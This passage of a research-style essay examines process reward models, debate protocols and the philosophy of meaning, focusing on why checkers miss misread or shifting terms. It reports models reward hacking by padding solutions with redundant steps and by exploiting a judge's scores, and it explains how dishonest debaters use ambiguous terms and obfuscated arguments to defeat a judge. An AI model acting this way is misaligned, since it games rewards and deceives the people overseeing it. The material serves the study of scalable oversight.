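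Song and colleagues give an example of such an error. The problem asks for a product of four terms in cosines, and the solution correctly reduces it to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8). It then uses the formula for the *sum* of two sines, which is a true identity, but the problem contains no sum. Math-Shepherd gave this step 78.5 out of 100, about the same as the correct steps before it. Gemini 2.0, used as a critic, gave it 100, while GPT-4o gave it 0. The solution still states the correct answer, 1/8, so checking the answer would not have caught the error.

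This step misapplies a theorem, but every word in it has its usual meaning, so a checker that knows ordinary trigonometry well knows enough to reject it. With the income rule, ordinary knowledge would mislead the checker. Good performance on domain consistency is therefore weak evidence that a checker would catch a misread term.

Neither benchmark isolates misused concepts, and neither does *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), which sorts its tests by pattern of reasoning. To do so, a benchmark would have to keep the steps fixed and change the definition in the question. The step "Her income is 27,500" would then be correct under one definition and wrong under the other, and a checker that gave it the same score both times would not be taking the definition into account.

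Song and colleagues planted errors in physics, chemistry and biology solutions and describe the PRMs' results as weaker than in mathematics, but their tables are less uniform. The average of the open PRMs fell by only about two points in biology and chemistry, and the largest of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored higher in biology (73.7) than in mathematics (68.2). General open models used as critics fell much further, from an average of 56.8 in mathematics to 48.3 in biology.

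Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B, another PRM, caught late errors more often than early ones, while the proprietary general models did about equally well at every position. A model often misreads a term early in a solution, when it sets out the quantities it will use, so these PRMs are weakest around the steps where such a misreading would begin.

### Approving plausible steps

Most PRMs are more likely to approve a wrong step than to reject a correct one. ReasonEval-7B passed 95.5% of the correct steps in PRMBench but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the strongest open PRMs, which approved 69.3% of wrong steps and rejected only about 4% of correct ones. GenPRM-7B, which writes critiques, is an exception. It caught 73.9% of wrong steps but passed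 barely half of the correct ones.

A PRM this lenient can still look useful. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs each choose the best of eight solutions to a problem. The PRMs' average accuracies ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, while their PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score, below random guessing, but it chose correct answers slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Accuracy did not correlate with PRMBench score, though this estimate is imprecise because it rests on seven PRMs with similar accuracies. Still, judging these PRMs by the answers they pick would reveal little about how well they find errors.

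Agrawal and colleagues show why false approvals do more damage than false rejections when a checker selects from many candidates. Suppose that a share p of the candidates is correct, and that the checker approves every correct candidate but also a share α of the wrong ones. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the selected one is correct approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

If half the candidates are correct and α is 0.4, the limit is 0.5/0.7, or 71%, however many candidates the model writes. If the checker instead approves half of the correct candidates and no wrong ones, there is a 94% chance that it approves at least one out of ten, and any candidate it approves is correct. This chance approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows.

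The formula also covers a checker that misinterprets a term the same way the model does. If that misinterpretation is the only error in the wrong candidates, the checker approves all of them. Then α is 1, the limit is p, and selection does no better than picking at random.

The leniency may come from imbalanced labels, since correct steps far outnumber wrong ones in data such as PRM800K. Agrawal and colleagues argue that, with this imbalance, the usual training penalty, which is applied to each step separately, trains a PRM to approve any step that looks plausible.

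Their remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of steps that could follow the same beginning, one right and one wrong. If the PRM scores them r⁺ and r⁻, the penalty is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty therefore depends only on the gap between the scores. PRM800K provided about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the researchers used a later step from the same solution as the wrong next step. In solving a quadratic equation, for example, a step that states the root may be true but come too early if the simplification hasn't been done. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs, of which they kept the 132,000 that were not too hard to learn from.

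With this training, the false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. These effects roughly cancel on ProcessBench. On its competition problems from the MATH set, the final version located the error in 72.6% of flawed solutions, up from 67.0%, but accepted 82.0% of correct solutions, down from 91.1%, so F1 hardly changed.

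The experiments support training on comparisons more strongly than they support the label-balance explanation. Agrawal and colleagues also trained the same PRM on the same pairs with the ordinary penalty. These labels were balanced, since each pair has one right and one wrong step, but the false-positive rate fell only to about 67%. Balanced labels alone did little to undo the bias, though the test is not decisive because the PRM had already learned from other data.

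PRISM barely changed the score on domain consistency, the category of interest here, which went from 66.3 to 67.1. Prerequisite sensitivity rose from 57.7 to 62.4, and detection of circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0. This fits the way the researchers built the extra pairs, because a step that comes too early usually uses its terms in the same sense as the rest of the solution. It therefore teaches a PRM about the order of steps but not the meaning of terms.

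### Judging a solution whole or in parts

Zhang and colleagues argue that scoring a step without seeing the later ones leads to judgements that seem plausible for that step but are wrong for the solution as a whole. GPRM also receives the later steps and its own judgements of the earlier ones. For each step, it writes out whether the step agrees with what came before, whether later steps use it reasonably, whether it still helps answer the question, and whether it is valid in itself.

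When the checker could not see the later steps, it located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. When it could see them, the share of misplaced errors fell to 15.7%. The researchers attribute much of this to solutions that explore and backtrack, where a step can look like a mistake until a later one returns to it. Without the later steps, an early version of GPRM scored 16 points lower on ProcessBench but only 1.3 points lower on PRMBench. If the researchers did not retrain the model for this comparison, part of the larger drop may be because it had learned to rely on the later steps.

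The ProcessBench results fit this pattern, but they don't separate the effect of reading whole solutions from other causes. The best critics read whole solutions and beat most PRMs, but they are also large and write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. At equal size, the order reverses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had an average F1 of 19.9 when prompted to read the whole solution, and 56.5 after training on PRM800K as a step-by-step scorer. Reading the whole solution helps a checker only if it can use the extra context, and a small model not trained for checking can't.

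Step-by-step judging also takes less computation when a solution is still being written. When a search is choosing the next step, the later steps don't exist yet, so GPRM must first complete every candidate. This used 72% more tokens but raised average accuracy from 48.6% to 55.0%. For a finished solution, the overhead was about 10%.

A checker that sees the whole solution is better placed to catch a term that changes meaning, because it can compare both uses. But seeing the whole may make a consistent misreading harder to catch. If an early step takes "income" to mean pay after tax and every later step does the same, a check on whether later steps make reasonable use of the early step will count in its favour. Passing on earlier verdicts carries the same risk, because an approval of the misreading becomes part of the evidence for the next step. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. In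 training, they planted miscalculations, invalid inferences, contradictions and departures from the question, and a consistent misreading need not involve any of the first three.

### When the score becomes a reward

When a PRM supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, its false approvals also affect the model being trained. Agrawal and colleagues use a standard result to show how strong this effect can be. Training often maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each step by e^(r/β), where r is the step's score, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 0.1 and a wrong step scores 0.8 while the right one scores 0.6, the odds of the wrong step over the right one grow by a factor of e², or about 7.

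Correct steps can also cause trouble if they are redundant. Suppose that training adds up the step scores, and that a solution has five steps worth 0.9 each, for a total of 4.5. If the model restates an earlier result five times and each restatement also scores 0.9, the total rises to 9, although the solution is no further along. PRMs are poor at detecting this redundancy. The open ones in the PRMBench comparison averaged 50.5 on it, about the level of guessing. Their training does little to teach them to detect it. For instance, when Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, they counted neutral steps as positive, so a harmless restatement would count as positive.

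Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that reward models good at choosing among finished solutions did not help in training, and sometimes made the result worse than rewarding correct answers alone. The models being trained had learned to collect reward by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, which is a form of reward hacking.

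*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why the Chinese company DeepSeek did not use PRMs to train its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. They also found it hard to judge whether a step was correct, because labels from models were unsatisfactory and human labeling did not scale. They expected a PRM to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it would have taken more compute and complicated the process. They still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

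Other results are more favourable. The Math-Shepherd experiments improved a model with step rewards, and Agrawal and colleagues report that a better PRM makes a better reward. They trained a small model using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward, before and after PRISM. Accuracy on grade-school problems was 31.2% with the original PRM and 42.5% with the PRISM version, but the PRISM version did slightly worse on two of the harder sets. They did not include a model trained on final answers alone, so the results show that one PRM was a better reward than the other on some problems, but not that either was better than rewarding final answers.

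Several remedies limit what a model can gain by adding steps. Gao and colleagues capped each step's reward at zero, so a step could lower the total reward but not raise it. They also tried using the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward, so that most of the terms cancel when the rewards are added up.

Zhang and colleagues mention a more recent method, CRM (2026), which makes each step's reward conditional on the earlier steps and uses the chain rule of probability to tie the rewards to the final outcome. If each reward is the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct given the earlier ones, the total is the logarithm of the probability that the whole chain is correct. No probability exceeds 1, so each logarithm is at most 0 and an extra step cannot raise the total.

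A designer can also gate the rewards, giving them only if a separate verifier accepts the final answer. Padding a failed solution then adds no reward, but padding a successful one might still add some.

These remedies address padding and errors that make the answer wrong, but all of them can miss a misread term. Misreading a term requires no extra steps, and a PRM that applies the same wrong meaning gives the reasoning a high score whether or not the score is conditional. The gate withholds step rewards only when the misreading changes the verdict. If that happens for 5% of applicants, as in the earlier example, the model still receives step rewards for the other 95%.

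## Chains in which a word changes meaning between steps

Logic textbooks often illustrate equivocation with this argument: the end of a thing is its perfection, and death is the end of life, so death is the perfection of life. The first premise is plausible if "end" means purpose, and the second is true if "end" means last event. A checker who reads each line charitably on its own will accept both premises. The conclusion also follows from them if "end" has the same sense in both.

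Each of those approvals is correct on some reading of the words, but the argument is sound only if every step holds on the same reading. Checking the steps separately does not establish this, because a checker may read a word differently at each step.

The income chain that begins with the rule's definition and ends with the wrong verdict fails this condition. It relies on two claims:

| Claim | If "income" means pay before tax | If "income" means pay after tax |
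|---|---|---|
| "Her income is 27,500." | False | True |
| "Anyone with an income below 30,000 qualifies." | True | False |

The applicant herself is a counterexample to the second claim when "income" means pay after tax, since she keeps 27,500 and the rule still excludes her. Both rows contain a "True", so each claim can pass a separate check, but neither column has two. (Two in one column would rule out a shift of meaning, though the reading might still not be the intended one.)

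### What a checker has to compare

To catch a shift of meaning, a checker has to compare the definition with every step that uses the term. When a PRM scores step 3 of the income chain, its input includes the definition in step 1, but training encourages it to compare the senses only if the training labels depend on them.

Comparing each use of a word with its definition is safer than comparing it with the previous use. "Income" might first mean pay before tax, then pay before tax but after pension contributions, and finally take-home pay. Each change is small enough to overlook. The latest use can also be misleading, as it was in Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment with redefined words.

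A checker can make the comparison by replacing the term with its definition. Step 3 then becomes "Her income before tax of 27,500 is below 30,000." This conflicts with step 2, which gives her earnings as 34,000, so an ordinary step check can find the error. Without a definition, a checker can still compare the uses with one another. This may reveal that the word has two senses, but not which one applies in the rule.

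### Ambiguous terms in AI debate

Researchers ran into this problem when they tested debate as a way to supervise AI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through a game in which two models take turns making short statements and a human judges which one gave the most true and useful information. The debaters can narrow a dispute down to one small claim, so the judge may be able to settle it without understanding the whole answer. The judge's last decision is much like a step check.

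Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea with people in place of models (*Writeup*, 2020). Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one. In one problem, the judge had to decide whether the water level would rise, fall or stay the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melted. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

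In free-form debates, dishonest debaters evaded questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case, so the team introduced a stricter format. Each argument consisted of two to four claims and had to fit into 250 characters, including the claim it supported. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and the last round decided the whole debate.

This made ambiguity easier to exploit, because the judge now saw only a small piece of the argument, with much of its context missing. Barnes and colleagues describe the basic trick using an ambiguous claim X. The dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. One reading of X is true but does not imply Y, while the other implies Y but is false. The debater waits to see which premise the opponent challenges, then claims to have meant the reading that makes that premise true.

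In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the remaining ice, which does displace more water than before, or the ice and air together, whose displacement does not change. The debater could mean the ice alone if the opponent disputed the increase, and the ice and air together if the opponent disputed the overflow.

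The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this did not work reliably within the character limit. The judge also could not simply rule against anyone who used an ambiguous term, since honest debaters inevitably use them too. A commenter on the writeup pointed out that a correct argument may use x for 2 in one place and 4 in another because it squared the number in between. This is harmless if the context makes each use clear. A checker therefore has to determine whether the conclusion depends on the two uses having the same meaning.

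### Cross-examination

The team's remedy was to make debaters answer for a term without knowing which answer would help them. With models as debaters, it would work like this:

1. A debater makes a claim, and the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent asks the copy what a term in the claim means. The copy has seen nothing after the claim, so it does not know which part of the argument is under attack.
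3. The opponent can ask the same question several times, for example ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
4. If the answers agree, the opponent challenges whichever part of the argument they make false. If they conflict, the opponent shows the judge the conflict.

Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the second count is right, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the second count is wrong because 7 is the only prime left. A copy of the debater must choose one of these meanings without knowing whether the opponent will dispute the count or the addition, and either choice exposes an error.

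People can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes. In one, the debaters returned to the point where the term first appeared, agreed on an answer and replayed the debate from there. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question, which gave debaters a reason to write down clearly what they meant.

Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice, but they didn't report accuracy with and without it. They also suspected that a mix of evasion and inconsistency could still defeat it. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that people can exploit ambiguous terms than that cross-examination prevents this. In theory, ordinary debate between debaters with unlimited computing power can settle problems in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Adding cross-examination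 extends this to problems in NEXP, where the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long.

The method could also be adapted to a single model's chain of thought, because a model is easy to copy. A checker could cut the income chain off after step 1, ask the model several times what "income" means, and compare the answers with the meaning step 3 requires. If the answers are "before tax", step 3 is wrong. This requires extra runs of the model for every term checked, and someone has to decide which terms to ask about.

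A model that gives the same wrong definition every time would still pass. In follow-up experiments described in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano gave debaters access to a "question-definer", a person who could say what the wording of the original problem meant. The question-definer saw neither the debate nor the answer, so the definition could not depend on which side it would help.

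### When nobody can find the faulty step

Barnes and Christiano then found a problem they could not fix, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the faulty step. Cross-examination does not help, because the debater can define every term clearly and answer every question consistently.

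Long arguments are vulnerable even when each step is very likely to be sound. If an argument depends on 100 steps, and each independently has a 99% chance of being sound, the whole argument has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 37%. Raising that to 90% would require a chance of about 99.9% for each step. In the physics debates, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim before they could favour the honest side, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

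The 37% figure assumes that errors in different steps are independent. If errors always occurred in all the steps together, the whole argument could be 99% likely to be sound. But if exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, the argument is certainly unsound even though each step is still 99% likely to be sound.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct arguments of this last kind. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks another claim A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is false, it is the first, and if A is true, it is the second, because F is false. Nobody knows whether A is true, so nobody knows which assertion to challenge. The debater then supports each assertion with two more, built in a similar way from a new claim that is also 50% likely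 to be true. The seventh round produces 128 assertions, of which exactly one is false, so each is 99.2% likely to be true.

Because only one of the 128 assertions is faulty, a step checker that gave each a score of 0.992 would be perfectly calibrated. Taking the lowest score as the probability that the whole argument is sound would give 0.992, and multiplying the scores would give about 0.37, but the true probability is zero. Checking one assertion at random would find the fault less than 1% of the time.

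As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, dishonest debaters could build arguments like this for every physics problem they studied. The judge couldn't reject an argument for being long, because honest ones were long too. They mapped out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the reasoning filled in. They concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments that were short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contained many flaws.

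### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by changing who has to locate the error. One model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and claims that the estimate is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim, and the rounds continue until the subclaims are small enough for a human to judge.

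The prover earns a reward for correctly saying in which direction the estimator is wrong. Let p be the estimator's probability, and let v be 1 if the subclaim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The basic reward is v − p if the prover said "too low" and p − v if it said "too high". (In the full protocol, later rounds carry more weight, and all but the last compare the estimator's new probabilities with its old ones instead of with the truth.)

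Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The estimator only had to put a reasonable probability on each subclaim, without finding the false one.

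Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps a dishonest prover's average reward low, using computation comparable to the prover's. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, if the probability of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the probability of error in the conclusion must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number.

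Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A long chain of thought in which every step is essential is about as unstable as an argument can be. With 100 such steps, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong, as with the single hidden fault above.

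If a question has no stable argument, the protocol rejects even a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot tell true from false arguments that rely on unstable breakdowns. Prover-estimator debate therefore solves the original problem of telling them apart only for questions that also have a stable argument. For mathematical subclaims, which often depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply formal proofs for a computer to check.

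The guarantees also hold only on average over many questions, so a particular verdict can still be wrong. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each round can use only a few.

The last round of the debate includes a safeguard against shifts of meaning, similar to cross-examination. The prover has to supply its basic evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so it cannot adapt that evidence to the point in dispute. Human judgement then settles the round, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the problem of systematic errors in that judgement to future work.

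An early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error. A larger problem is that the proof shows a good estimator exists but not how to train one. It constructs the estimator step by step, and each step uses the true answers, which are not available in practice.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both sides on questions about long passages. They used small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and had stronger language models judge the final claims. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. The larger models showed no clear improvement either.

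The subclaims also drifted from the claims they were meant to support. In a sample debate, the first subclaim did not properly represent the main claim, and the next was not directly related to the first, so a correct verdict on the last subclaim would have been little evidence about the original answer. This resembles a shift in a word's meaning, except that the whole subject changes.

Guan and Hou do not think their results refute prover-estimator debate. They call the failure structural and not a matter of scale, but they also list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes, and their experiments cannot separate these explanations. They did not measure obfuscation, so their work does not test whether the protocol prevents it in practice.

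Simpler forms of debate have had better results with stronger models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge. Debate helped in code, logic and mathematics when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when researchers trained a model directly on another model's judgements of its mathematics, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem. Terms in these subjects usually have fixed meanings, so the results are only weak evidence about debates that depend on an ambiguous word.

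## Why valid inferences cannot fix what a word means, and what might

A consistent misreading is harder to catch than a shift of meaning because the steps agree with one another. With its unstated premise added, the second version of the income chain runs:

1. Her income is 27,500.
2. Anyone with an income below 30,000 qualifies.
3. So she qualifies.

An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This one is valid, and stays valid if "income" is replaced in both places by "take-home pay", "pay before tax" or "shoe size". Its validity depends only on the pattern: her number is below a limit, and anyone whose number is below the limit qualifies. A checker that judged validity perfectly would approve every version, so its approval can't show what the model used "income" to mean.

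In the chain where "income" changes sense, each of the word's two meanings makes one of the premises false. A checker can therefore reject the chain once it has settled on a meaning, but it has to get that meaning from somewhere other than the inference.

The mathematician David Hilbert saw this as a feature of geometry. He reportedly said that it should be possible to replace "points, lines and planes" with "tables, chairs and beer mugs". One of his axioms implies that any two points lie on exactly one line. Suppose that each pair in a group of three friends has lunch together once. If "point" means friend and "line" means lunch, the axiom is still true, because any two friends share exactly one lunch. Anything that follows from the axiom is then also true of friends and lunches, by the same proof, for instance that two different lunches have at most one friend in common.

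### Relabelling three applicants

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued around 1980 that even testing whether sentences are true, as well as whether inferences are valid, would not fix what the words mean. Given one reading that makes a set of sentences true, he could construct another that also makes them true by swapping the objects around and adjusting what every word refers to.

Suppose Ann earns 20,000 before tax, Ben 25,000 and Cleo 40,000, so Ann and Ben qualify for the benefit. The relabelling replaces Ann with Ben, Ben with Cleo and Cleo with Ann.

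| Expression | Ordinary reading | Relabelled reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Cleo |
| "Cleo" | Cleo | Ann |
| "qualifies" | Ann, Ben | Ben, Cleo |
| "earns more than" | Cleo over Ben, Cleo over Ann, Ben over Ann | Ann over Cleo, Ann over Ben, Cleo over Ben |

"Ann qualifies" is true on the ordinary reading because Ann is on the list for "qualifies". It is also true on the relabelled reading, where the sentence is about Ben and he is on the new list. "Cleo qualifies" is false on both readings, and "Cleo earns more than Ben" is true on both. More complex sentences built from these expressions also keep their truth values, because the truth of a sentence formed with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, and "every" and "some" still range over the same three people.

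One reply is that "Ann" refers to Ann because people gave her that name and passed it on. Putnam answered that this explanation only adds more sentences, which can also be reinterpreted by relabelling. His critics respond that the causal link itself connects the name to the person, whether or not anyone describes it.

Philosophers now have a similar dispute about language models. Koch uses a causal theory of reference, inspired by Saul Kripke, to argue that names and words for kinds can have their usual reference when models use them. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models' outputs lack meaning and that neither deference to human speakers nor the relations between concepts can supply it, but that people can still gain knowledge from those outputs.

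Even if Koch is right that a model's words inherit their reference from ordinary writing, "income" may inherit an everyday sense that the benefit rule overrides. This misreading is easier to detect than a relabelling because it changes whether "Her income is 27,500" is true, so someone who knows the rule can find it. Putnam's argument shows the limit of what sentences alone can fix, but the fault it describes is unlikely to occur in practice.

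### Plus and quus

Kripke raised a related problem about finite records in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes as the most widely discussed commentary on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defines a function called quus:

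x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Plus and quus give the same answer for all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. A checker could mark all of these sums correct without learning which function the person was using. The functions differ at 68 and 57, for example, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Testing that sum would rule out this version of quus. But every finite record has a largest number, and a version that departs from addition only above that number will fit the record.

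Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about the person made "+" mean plus rather than quus all along. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the sceptic's target as the idea that what a speaker meant in the past determines correct use in the future. Someone checking a model asks only whether it will use the word as intended in the next case.

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, apply the quus problem to language models. A model learns from a finite set of examples, so it may have picked up a pattern that departs from the intended one somewhere beyond them. This could happen even with familiar numbers. A model might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it gives 5. Tanswell and Berg also do not assume that models follow rules at all. A random number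 generator might happen to produce 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, which fits "add 2" although the generator follows no such rule. They conclude that a model's good track record can make people almost certain of its results, but cannot provide the kind of justification that mathematicians expect from a proof.

One objection is that a human colleague might also mean quus. Tanswell and Berg reply that people have similar biology and culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in this way and are easy to correct when they do. They argue that models are more like an alien intelligence and already behave in strange and unpredictable ways.

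This reply makes the argument depend partly on evidence about models. Tanswell and Berg say that the argument does not require models to stay unreliable, but much of their evidence for erratic behaviour comes from GPT-4 and earlier systems. If later models diverged from people as rarely as people diverge from one another, experience would no longer be a reason to favour the human colleague. In more recent contract tests by Wu and Xiao, models that were not given a definition often used a word's usual meaning, a mistake that a person could easily make too.

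### Axioms and the word "every"

A mathematician might say that the axioms of arithmetic exclude quus. In 1888, Richard Dedekind characterised the whole numbers by zero and a successor operation, which takes each number to the next. Zero is not a successor, and different numbers have different successors. His induction axiom adds that any set containing zero, and the successor of each of its members, contains every number. Two equations then define addition:

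- x + 0 = x
- x + (the successor of y) = the successor of (x + y)

Quus breaks the first equation, because 57 quus 0 is 5. Dedekind also proved that his axioms have only one model, up to relabelling. Given any two systems that satisfy them, matching zero with zero and each successor with the corresponding successor pairs off all their members.

The proof relies on the induction axiom covering *every* set of numbers, which requires second-order logic. First-order logic can state induction only for properties that a formula expresses, so its axioms also have other models. Suppose we add to the axioms a name c and the endless list of sentences "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1" and so on. The ordinary numbers satisfy any finite part of this list if c is large enough. By the compactness theorem, some model satisfies the axioms and the whole list, and in that model c is larger than every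 ordinary number.

A defender of Dedekind who insists that "every set" really means every set is assuming that those words already have their intended meaning, and a sceptic who doubts "plus" can doubt them too. When people explain addition as counting two heaps together, Kripke similarly replies that by "count" they may have meant "quount", which gives different results from counting for large heaps.

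Axioms still help in practice, because people disagree less about "every" than about most other words. The benefit rule's definition of income as income before tax helps in the same way. It replaces an ambiguous word with words that readers are more likely to understand alike, although someone could still misread "before tax".

### Dispositions and natural properties

Another reply is that people mean addition if they are disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke had three main objections. People have no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime. Some people are disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and the theory would seem to imply that they mean a different function, for which those answers are correct. And a meaning should determine what someone *ought* to answer, not just what they *will* answer, which is all a disposition determines.

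Not everyone accepts the last objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) describes a continuing dispute over whether correct use implies any "ought". Some philosophers argue that calling a red object green makes a statement false but breaks no rule of meaning. Reiland, in *Rule-Following II*, thinks that Kripke's point holds for words, because speakers use them intentionally and their meanings have to guide that use. He does not think it applies to mental representation in general, because much of it is unintentional.

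Reiland describes Warren's recent attempt to answer the other two objections. Warren counts a disposition only if it survives rechecking and shows up in the great majority of normal situations, which excludes careless mistakes. He deals with very large numbers by building complex dispositions out of simple ones, much as people do long addition one column at a time.

Critics ask what makes a situation normal. Kripke defines a "tabair" as a table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair that is. If someone calls a table at the base of the tower a "table", they are correct if they mean table by the word and mistaken if they mean tabair. Miller and Sultanescu argue that Warren needs to explain why this situation is normal without assuming that the person means table.

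The benefit rule avoids the problem of error because it sets the standard independently of the model, so a model disposed to use take-home pay is disposed to be wrong. A tester can investigate that disposition directly by giving the model cases, but the problem of finitude remains because the tester can run only a finite number of them. Since a model may give different answers to the same prompt, the result is often a rate of correct use rather than a yes or no.

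David Lewis proposed another way to exclude quus in 1983. He argued that some properties are more natural than others because they correspond more closely to the world's structure. The best interpretation of a person's thoughts assigns the most natural properties that fit the evidence, so on that interpretation the person is thinking about tables rather than tabairs. Merino-Rajme objects that people have no access to facts about naturalness and so can't be guided by them. Reiland agrees about the meanings of words, but thinks the objection doesn't affect Lewis's account of thought.

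When a rule or contract defines a term, the more natural reading can be the wrong one. Pay before tax and take-home pay are both natural quantities, so naturalness is no help in deciding which one a rule means. In the contract where "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit, the intended meaning is the less natural one. Preferring natural meanings would help a checker dismiss quus but could lead it to misread this contract.

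### Correction by a community

Kripke's own answer, which he presents as Wittgenstein's, is that no fact about an individual determines what she means. Instead, people say that someone means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when her answers differ.

Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, keeps a role for other people in rule-following but defends the idea that there really are rules to follow. He imagines creatures who do not yet follow rules, but who act together and teach their young. If two of them disagree about whether something belongs to a class, they conclude that at least one of them is not functioning properly, and so treat the disagreement as evidence of error rather than a difference in habit.

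Pettit says that most rule-following runs on habit. He compares the oversight of these habits to a cowboy who rides behind the cattle and steps in only when an animal goes off track. A caseworker's habit of reading "income" as take-home pay would continue until a verdict looked wrong to someone who knew the definition. If most reviewers share the everyday reading, their corrections will reinforce the mistake.

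Tanswell and Berg argue that replies like these do not apply to language models, because the replies depend on coordination and ways of life that models do not share. Their claim may be too strong, since models learn from human writing and people do correct them. They also raise a more practical worry, that correction may get harder as models improve. People are bad at staying alert for rare errors, and it is hard to predict what mistakes a deviant concept would cause.

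### What 300 passed cases establish

None of these replies gives certainty, but a tester may be satisfied with a low failure rate. If a model fails a share p of cases, the chance that it passes 300 cases drawn independently at random is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, or about 4.9% when p is 1%. So after 300 passes without a failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To conclude that it is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 passes without a failure.

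This is a useful test for the income misreading. If the misreading changes the verdict for 5% of applicants, a model that always makes it has about a one in five million chance of passing 300 random cases. If it changes the verdict for only 0.5%, the chance rises to 22%, even though the model gets every applicant in that 0.5% wrong.

The bound holds only for cases drawn the same way as those tested. If an office tests the model only on applicants who earn less than 25,000 before tax, the misreading never changes the verdict, so the model could pass 3,000 cases as easily as 300. Likewise, tests that use only numbers below 57 cannot distinguish quus from plus. Checking the income figure itself exposes the misreading for every applicant who pays tax.

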